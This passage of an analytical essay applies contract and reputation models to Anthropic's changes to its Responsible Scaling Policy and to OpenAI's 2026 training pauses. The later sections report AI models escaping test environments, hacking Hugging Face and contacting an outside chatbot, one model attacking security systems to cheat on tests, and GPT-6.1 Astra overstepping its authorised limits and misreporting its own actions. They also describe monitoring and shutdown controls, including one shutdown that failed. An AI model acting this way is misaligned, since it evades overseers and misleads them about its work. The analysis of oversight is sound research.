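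Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that a contract can also fail to commit the firm that signs it when competitors can't see the contract. This happens if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of motivating the agent, and the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thinks that these conditions usually fail. Terms that a principal adopts for ordinary reasons may then commit it as a side effect. For example, a developer that controls costs by paying project leaders a bonus for staying within budget might also make its cutoffs easier to keep.

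Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, find that a contract has no strategic effect if the parties can renegotiate it without friction, even if it is public. They also find that a secret contract can still affect how a game is played if nobody can change it.

They also describe how hidden information could help a commitment survive renegotiation. In their bargaining example, a player wants to commit to refusing low offers, so it signs a contract with a third party under which it would gain nothing by accepting one. When a low offer arrives, the player would like to amend the contract and accept. If the third party can't see the offer, it may suspect that the offer was generous and that the player just wants to pay it less, so it refuses the amendment. In their other example, however, the contract has no effect once the player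 can renegotiate it.

An organization that holds a developer's pledge could be in a similar position. If it cannot check what rivals have achieved, it might reasonably distrust a developer that cites their progress when asking for a waiver. This distrust would make the pledge stronger, but it would also block waivers when the developer was telling the truth and a longer run was better for everyone.

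### Reputation

A developer may also keep a promise because breaking it would cost it other people's trust. Let g be the one-off gain from breaking the promise and r the value, in each later period, of being trusted. (This r is unrelated to the discount rate in Guo's model.) Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the developer gives to the next period relative to this one. If a breach destroys trust for good, it costs δr + δ²r + δ³r and so on, which adds up to δr/(1 − δ). The developer keeps its promise if

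g ≤ δr/(1 − δ).

Suppose that trust is worth 0.5 a month to the developer, perhaps because it brings lighter regulation, and that δ is 0.9. The developer's reputation is then worth 4.5. That is more than the 2.3 it would gain by continuing the run after the rival's advance, so it stops on day 11 as promised.

If outsiders had only an even chance of noticing the breach, the expected loss would be 2.25, and the developer would continue the run instead. This is a serious problem for rules about single research runs, which outsiders seldom see.

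Reputation also restrains a developer less if one success could end the race, a possibility that the drug regulator in McClellan's model doesn't face. Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance that some company achieves a decisive lead, after which nobody's reputation for keeping promises matters. The effective weight on the next month drops from 0.9 to 0.81, so the value of the developer's reputation drops from 4.5 to about 2.1, which is less than the gain from the breach. That gain would probably also be larger, because the developer might win the race during the extra days.

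Even a strong reputation protects a promise only if the developer would gain less by breaking it than its reputation is worth. A developer whose reputation is worth 4.5 might honour dozens of deadlines when breaking each would gain it only 1 or 2, then break one when the gain was 20, even with the same motives. A good record on small promises is therefore weak evidence of what the developer would do on the verge of a major breakthrough.

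The threat to withdraw trust has to be believable too. Dewatripont and Maskin note that punishments in repeated games can also be renegotiated, because carrying them out can hurt both sides. For instance, a government that relies on a developer's models may prefer to accept an apology after a breach. A developer that expects to be forgiven has much less to lose by breaking its promise.

### When outsiders can't see how committed a developer is

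Outsiders often have to judge a promise without knowing what the developer would lose by breaking it. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studied this problem in a model where a principal offers a contract, the agent acts on it, and the principal then either honours it or takes a default option. The less attractive the default option, the more commitment power the principal has, but only the principal knows how attractive the option is. Li proved that every principal does exactly as well as if everyone knew it had the least commitment power possible.

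In Li's main example, a borrower offers an investor an interest rate, and the investor decides how much to invest. If the borrower defaults, a court takes its assets, so a borrower with more assets has more to lose. Suppose a strong borrower has assets of 0.75 and a weak one has 0.1. If the investor could see the assets, the strong borrower would offer 50% interest and earn 0.25, while the weak one could credibly offer only about 9% and would earn about 0.083. If the investor can't see the assets, both offer about 9% and earn about 0.083.

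A strong borrower can earn less than a weak one. Suppose 80% of borrowers are strong and both kinds offer 50%. The investor knows that weak borrowers will default, so invests only 0.2. The strong borrower repays and earns 0.1, while the weak one defaults and earns 0.3.

If a borrower instead offers slightly less than 20%, an investor who was sure of repayment would still invest almost 0.2, and a strong borrower would earn about 0.16. A weak borrower would do slightly worse than before whatever the investor believed, because it never pays the interest and would receive a slightly smaller investment. The investor should therefore conclude that only a strong borrower would make this offer. Once investors reason this way, strong borrowers abandon the 50% contract and the arrangement fails.

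Game theorists call this way of interpreting unexpected offers the Intuitive Criterion. Li shows that it rules out every arrangement in which some principals honour a contract and others break it. This leaves only contracts that the least committed principal would honour.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The principal always wants the agent to do more, but breaks the contract if the agent does enough.
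- The agent has less reason to act if it expects the principal to break the contract.
- Principals differ only in how attractive their default option is.
- A contract that motivates the agent more strongly costs the principal more to honour.

The result also requires technical conditions, and Li extends a version of it to cases where breaking a contract destroys value as well as transferring it.

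This partly applies to a promise to stop. A developer may want governments to hold off on regulating it, and the more they hold off, the more it might gain by continuing the run. But developers differ in many ways besides how much they would lose by breaking the promise, including how much they expect to earn from a finished model.

The model also assumes that the parties deal with each other only once. Li notes that earlier models of repeated relationships reach the opposite conclusion: hidden differences in commitment do affect the contract. Li suggests that the repetition, or the way those papers choose among possible equilibria, may explain the difference. Li's result is therefore most relevant to a promise about one exceptional event, such as stopping just short of a decisive breakthrough, where reputation is also weakest.

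In Li's model, publishing information can help only if it rules out the worst case. With a credit rating, each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower in its band. By the same reasoning, an audit that found a developer was probably sincere would not make its promise more credible if the developer might still lose almost nothing by breaking it. To gain anything, the developer would have to show that it would lose at least some definite amount by breaking its promise.

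## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying more capable models whenever it lacked the safeguards to keep their risks acceptable. It made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework an AI company published. The RSP is voluntary and Anthropic can amend it alone, so the promise could hold only if the company still wanted to keep it when a pause was required. Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026, and the fourth revision removed the promise.

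### What the first version promised

Version 1.0 consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, required stronger protection against misuse and theft for models that could help people make biological weapons. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Williams and Freund explain this rule in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization.

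When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more. Its promise was therefore more specific about safeguards it could probably build in time than about those most likely to force a long halt.

Version 1.0 also made an exception for an "extreme emergency", when Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

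Careless rivals are much more common than emergencies, so a race with them could now release Anthropic from its promise. But the exception was in a footnote, and the opening of the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic repeatedly rewrote the capability threshold closest to research agents. The table covers the versions that changed it.

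| Version | Threshold | What Anthropic promised to do there |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | AI can replicate and adapt autonomously | Apply stricter safeguards, or pause |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development | Apply stricter safeguards, or pause |
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI R&D-4: AI can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | Make a case that it has dealt with the risks from AI pursuing the wrong goals |
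| | AI R&D-5: AI can dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI | Apply safeguards beyond ASL-3, or pause |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI can fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue published safety goals and report on the risks |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, but "progress" means AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI can replace all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or has plausibly driven a doubling in the pace of progress | As in 3.0 |

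Autonomous replication means, roughly, that an AI can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would only test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, but later concluded that replication at the level it first chose did not call for ASL-3. It added the AI research threshold because AI that speeds up AI development could outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks.

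Version 2.0 also loosened how Anthropic decided whether a model had reached a threshold. The first version specified tests in advance and required the company to run them every three months, with a margin meant to catch a model well before it became dangerous. Version 2.0 instead required an argument that the model was far enough from the threshold, and allowed six months between assessments.

Anthropic had already missed some of the old requirements. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) discloses that it finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the promised margin. It judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

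These were small lapses, and Anthropic reported them itself. Its reasons for the looser rules are also plausible, and they count as new information. The three-month schedule had rushed the testing, and Anthropic's techniques could not yet measure the margin with confidence. But Anthropic didn't state in the changelog how close its models were to the old replication threshold, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the company dropped a threshold that had proved meaningless or one that it was about to reach.

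In March 2025, version 2.1 split the research threshold in two and added one for weapons. It also ended a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic had models at the level below, because, Anthropic said, dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards within two months, about when the old commitment would have required it to define the tests for ASL-4.

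### The security standard of May 2025

A developer can also weaken a halt clause by requiring less of its safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard sets out which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before 14 May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On that date, Anthropic amended a footnote in version 2.2 to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

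Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time later that month, at most 17 days after the change. If it had been unable to meet the standard, its own policy would have required it to hold the model back.

In the changelog, Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which Anthropic thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees would be able to steal a model anyway. And the danger at AI R&D-4 was mostly that an AI system would sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft.

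One difficulty with this reasoning is that if a single thief published the weights, Anthropic could not fix the problem as it might fix a jailbreak. Anthropic may well have been right that the old standard was too strict. But its explanation cites no recent discovery or event, so the company could apparently have made the same argument months earlier.

Anthropic may have found that it couldn't meet the old standard and changed it to avoid delaying a model. Or the people preparing to apply the standard may have read it closely for the first time and noticed a mistake. We can't tell which without knowing whether Anthropic's security could have stopped a sophisticated insider in May 2025, and the changelog doesn't include that information.

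The rest of the episode is more favourable to the policy. Anthropic's tests left it unable to argue convincingly that its models could not seriously help someone make a biological weapon, though they had not established that the models could. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. To comply, it built better classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and found that it could do this at a reasonable cost. The if-then rule therefore changed what the company did, in a case where it could afford to comply.

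### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Because of this difficulty, it had promised when it launched the previous model to report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable. Two weeks after the February statement, version 3.0 dropped AI R&D-4, kept a single threshold based on the much more demanding AI R&D-5, and removed the unilateral promise to pause.

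Anthropic's central argument is that the catastrophic risk from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, whereas its old policy committed it to making its own models acceptably safe whatever the others did. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development. It would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world could end up less safe than if it had continued. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that the company also warned in June that slowing down alone could backfire.

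Anthropic had once hoped that when one of its models crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act as well. But the evidence was unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the risk might not be low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more capable models are available before the studies finish.

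Meanwhile, governments had moved slowly and become more concerned with competitiveness. Some safeguards the policy envisaged for later models also looked impossible for a single company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organization RAND judged that security able to stop the most capable attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

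Williams and Freund report another justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force Anthropic to take very costly measures or pause. The company therefore had an incentive not to declare a crossing, which could give a misleading picture of the risks.

The collective-action argument is a good reason to make a promise depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic's promise already depended on them under the old policy, through the exception it widened in October 2024. Version 3.0 changed the default. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

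The default matters a great deal when nobody is sure what rivals are doing. The old exception required Anthropic to decide that a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and then to press the government to act. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can continue without making that finding.

It is also unclear how much the stakes had changed. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It was therefore acting on a forecast about competition, perhaps a good one. By its own account, it was also responding to a rule that might soon constrain it, since it chose to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

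Whether a unilateral pause would make the world less safe depends partly on how far behind the careless developers are. A three-month pause does little to help a company that is a year behind. It also depends on how others would react. Anthropic thought its evidence was too ambiguous to persuade them. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have led to action on the collective problem. Their point has some merit, because a pause is expensive and so could show how worried a company was even when its test results were unclear.

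### The charge of a broken commitment

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Somebody might, for example, have taken a job at Anthropic because it had promised to stop if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because the company was known for one responsible practice or another. If the promise to pause was among those practices, Anthropic had already gained from the promise before dropping it, which is the situation in which Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts trouble.

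Anthropic replies that it always planned the RSP as a living document that would change as models became more capable. This answers the charge of dishonesty better than the charge of unreliability. If the policy was always open to revision, revising it did not violate its terms. But then the promise was never a commitment in the economists' sense, because Anthropic could withdraw it before it required a halt. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave many people the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct them. They also note that people still disagree about how strong the promise was.

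The procedure for changing the policy offers outsiders little protection. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. If the policy had required six months' notice, the old security standard would have stayed in force throughout May 2025.

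Williams and Freund, giving their own views and not the Centre's, were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but later became more positive. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, partly because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the overall risk even when it was adding a lot.

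Williams and Freund also see real gains. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain its decisions to proceed and cover some models that only its own staff use. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. But Anthropic largely evaluates its own work, and if it admits to an unacceptable risk in a report while defending deployment, that will cause less alarm than a broken promise would have. Williams and Freund think the company could have promised more without waiting for rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

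Much of their case depends on Anthropic having been unlikely to pause anyway. If so, dropping the promise removed little protection and gave the public a more accurate idea of what to expect. If there had been even a one-in-four chance of a pause, the public lost protection that a risk report doesn't replace.

### What counts as doubling the pace

Version 3.0's research threshold, fitting two years of progress into one, could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the second meaning. That threshold is harder to reach because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. On its page of updates, Anthropic describes this as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes" that brought the wording closer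 to what it had intended.

Doubling the pace is a demanding condition because gains in AI multiply. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, a year would bring two ninefold gains in succession, for an 81-fold gain.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, dealt with another ambiguity. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, and that AI brings it back up to that pace. AI has then doubled the speed of progress compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, because the trend might simply be continuing. The company added that the idea had proved difficult to put into practice.

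In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research was very low.

Anthropic's next report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

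No available measurement is precise enough to settle such a close call. METR later estimated that progress had doubled, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

The July redefinition may not have affected the result. It excluded a case in which overall progress was steady or slowing, whereas Anthropic's progress was speeding up. But the changelog contains no estimate under the earlier wording, so readers can't tell from it whether the new definition kept the company below the threshold.

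### Why the revisions came when they did

Several of the requirements that Anthropic loosened were already in force or about to apply. The requirements it added were mostly further from applying. It wrote the first AI research threshold, and then split it, before any of its models had needed ASL-3 safeguards. A developer without commitment power would tend to behave like this, because a strict rule constrains it little until a model is close to triggering it.

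A developer that was sincerely learning might behave similarly, since people often discover a rule's flaws when they try to apply it. But such a developer should sometimes find that its rules are too weak. Anthropic did go beyond its rules at times, by applying ASL-3 on ambiguous evidence and by promising the sabotage reports. Neither step required it to halt, so they provide little evidence of what it would have done if its rules had required a halt.

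Anthropic's internal records might show whether the approaching deadline led it to change its security standard. If Anthropic could have met the old standard in May 2025 without delaying a model, the deadline probably had little to do with the change. If its staff had already warned that they would miss the standard, the deadline was probably the main reason for it. Anthropic could have given the same published reasons in either case, so readers can't tell from them which is true.

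### Meeting the threshold in November 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a major acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet its AI research threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because it counts expected doublings as well as observed ones.

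Under the policy a year earlier, reaching AI R&D-5 would have required either a pause or safeguards beyond ASL-3. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine its risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version omits important information. This duty may not apply yet, because the company's finding was about future models. Anthropic has to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

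The announcement fits the argument that the old policy discouraged candour. Suppose that denying a crossing would do Anthropic 120 units of harm in lost trust if the denial turned out to be wrong, while a halt would do 100 units of harm and an outside review 5. If admitting the crossing forces a halt, Anthropic gains by admitting it only when it is at least 83% sure. If admitting it leads only to a review, being about 4% sure is enough. Other factors could also explain the announcement. The models had improved, and a company can be sued for leaving a known risk out of a share prospectus.

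Version 3.4 still appeared to be the latest on 12 November, when Zinner found nothing newer than the August risk report on Anthropic's policy page. In the 2 November filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a daily news briefing. The company was also planning a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

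On 30 November Anthropic paused only the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was for six weeks, to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, and Amodei said he might extend it in January if progress on safety and security was not good enough (Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, but that the company should slow down, and would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

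The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But six weeks without a release costs far less than the open-ended halt in the original policy would, and it does not by itself prevent the company from using the model in its own research.

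## OpenAI's halted training runs in summer 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training and, for several weeks, held back its largest planned reinforcement learning (RL) run, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the rewards it receives. This went further than the six-week delay Anthropic announced that November, which held back a release but not necessarily any research. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI's safety framework still had a halt clause, and one of OpenAI's models was close to triggering it.

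### What the Preparedness Framework required

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under that version, the company scored each model's risk on a four-step scale, both with and without safeguards. If a model still scored "critical", the top step, with safeguards in place, OpenAI had to stop developing it.

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced this rule in April 2025. OpenAI had decided that rerunning capability tests on a model with its safeguards on was a flawed way to judge the safeguards. The new version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards during development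 as well.

The halt clause applies at the Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The clauses for the other two areas are almost identical.

Under a literal reading of the framework, the halt ends once OpenAI has written down its standards. Another part of the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so writing a standard is not enough. But OpenAI both writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. In 2025, OpenAI had described in detail only the safeguards for the High level. Anthropic had likewise left its highest safety levels largely undefined.

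The clause on AI research is the most relevant to research agents. OpenAI would have to halt if it had a superhuman research agent, or if a model had cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of its 2024 level for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace. A company whose progress AI had sped up threefold would have passed Anthropic's threshold, but not OpenAI's unless it also had a superhuman research agent.

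An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members and makes all final decisions. OpenAI's framework explicitly lets its leadership act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the people the halt clause is meant to restrain can also rewrite it.

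The Preparedness Framework was still in force in summer 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements.

### From the Hugging Face incident to Astra's release

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services.

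OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company responded. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then went through the workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes first.

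OpenAI also paused RL training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It used the time to test its own research environments for weaknesses by attacking them, and to extend its monitoring. At a security conference in early August, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

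Astra, an upcoming OpenAI model, had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, but on the night of 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

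By 18 August the two-week pause was over, but a significant number of Astra and cybersecurity workloads were still on hold, as was the largest planned RL run. OpenAI said it would first do smaller-scale training and tests to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. It moved safety research to the new environments before other work.

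OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In an expert-led assessment, Astra had also broken through the defences of a hardened web browser.

On the same day, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It had tested Astra, and earlier models without their production safeguards, on very hard tasks where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks when testers tried to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

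OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September. By 11 September, demand was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). This was at most five weeks after OpenAI first said that the model might be at the Critical level.

OpenAI's descriptions of the large run differ. In August the company called the run "planned", which suggests that it had not begun. In September it wrote that it had "restarted" a run that was "previously paused". The difference affects how much OpenAI gave up, because postponing a run that has not begun is easier than halting one that is half finished, when more money has been spent.

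### A stopping rule for single runs

The August statement also contains a stopping rule for a single run, which safety frameworks generally lack. The rule relies on a monitoring system with several stages. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, the model generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity.

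If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule makes stopping the default. A team that wants its agent to continue has to prove that nothing is wrong, and a deadline limits how long it can debate this. The trigger is also fairly precise, unlike a condition such as "until safeguards are adequate".

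The rule has weaknesses too. The research team, which may want the run to continue, helps decide whether the alert is false. OpenAI names no penalty for missing the deadline and no condition for restarting a paused run. If the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the system first detected a problem. Like Anthropic's live monitoring, the rule covers only dangerous behaviour, so it would not end a hopeless project.

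A developer gains little by breaking such a rule, since pausing one run for a few hours disrupts its work far less than holding back a model. But this depends on the number of false alarms. A team that received one a month could stop the run every time, while a team that received five a day would be under pressure to clear them without investigating properly.

Ongoing monitoring uses more resources. OpenAI estimated that it takes computing equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use for inference (running a model, as opposed to adjusting it). The monitoring requirement covers RL training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Since August, it has also covered any use of Astra with tools. Before the summer, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

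### A failed shutdown and a second pause

On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted a chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

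If this was a top-priority alert, the staff should have cleared it or paused the run within half an hour, and they missed that deadline by about two hours. Nothing suggests anyone wanted the run to continue. Perhaps the person who acknowledged the alert assumed the automatic shutdown had worked. A developer can sincerely intend to keep a stopping rule and still break it because the off switch is faulty or because nobody checks that the run has ended.

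OpenAI responded with a broader pause than the one in August. It suspended training, testing and any use of tools for its most capable models until it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing. It also abandoned training the model that had escaped and planned to start over with better alignment methods.

A developer with a soft budget constraint finds it hard to abandon a partly trained model. But a model that breaks out of its environment may be worth less to its developer, so OpenAI might have abandoned such a model even if it had never promised to.

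By 23 October the company had resumed training, with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause therefore lasted at most about a month.

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can halt the output of models in research workloads within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

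These changes address the failure of 20 September, when an order to stop had no effect. But a faster switch does not make anyone more willing to use it. The automatic halt is a stronger commitment, provided that it works and nobody turns it off, because it takes effect before a manager can argue for an exception.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

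Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). According to Kanchwala (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorized limits and the other whether it reported its own actions.

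Persistence helps make a research agent useful because it lets the agent work through obstacles without asking for help. OpenAI gave up a model because it was harder to control, even though it was probably better at its job in this respect.

OpenAI withheld the model from the public because of test results, which is better evidence of caution than a pause ordered after a hack. But it had not published a pass mark for these tests in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether the results obliged it to withhold the model. Doing so also cost OpenAI less than it would cost a company with a single product, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since a model that oversteps its authority and hides what it has done would have annoyed customers.

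### Which stops followed a written rule

The table sorts OpenAI's decisions by whether it had a relevant rule before the event.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Rule written beforehand? | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From July | No, it decided after the Hugging Face incident | A review of each workload |
| RL training on the latest models intended for release | For two weeks, over by 18 August | No, it decided after the same incident | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
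| Work on Astra that did not meet the new controls | From 7 August | Yes, the 2025 framework | Meeting the new controls |
| The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Partly, since it cited both the incident and Astra | New safety and security requirements |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Late September to October | No, it decided after the 20 September escape | Validated fixes and more adversarial testing |
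| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Confirmed 28 September | Partly, since it had a standard but no published pass mark | None, since it shelved the model |

The pause in work on Astra is the best example of a rule taking effect. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. OpenAI announced the pause within a day of deciding that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Axios described the slowdown as required by the framework and said it might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks.

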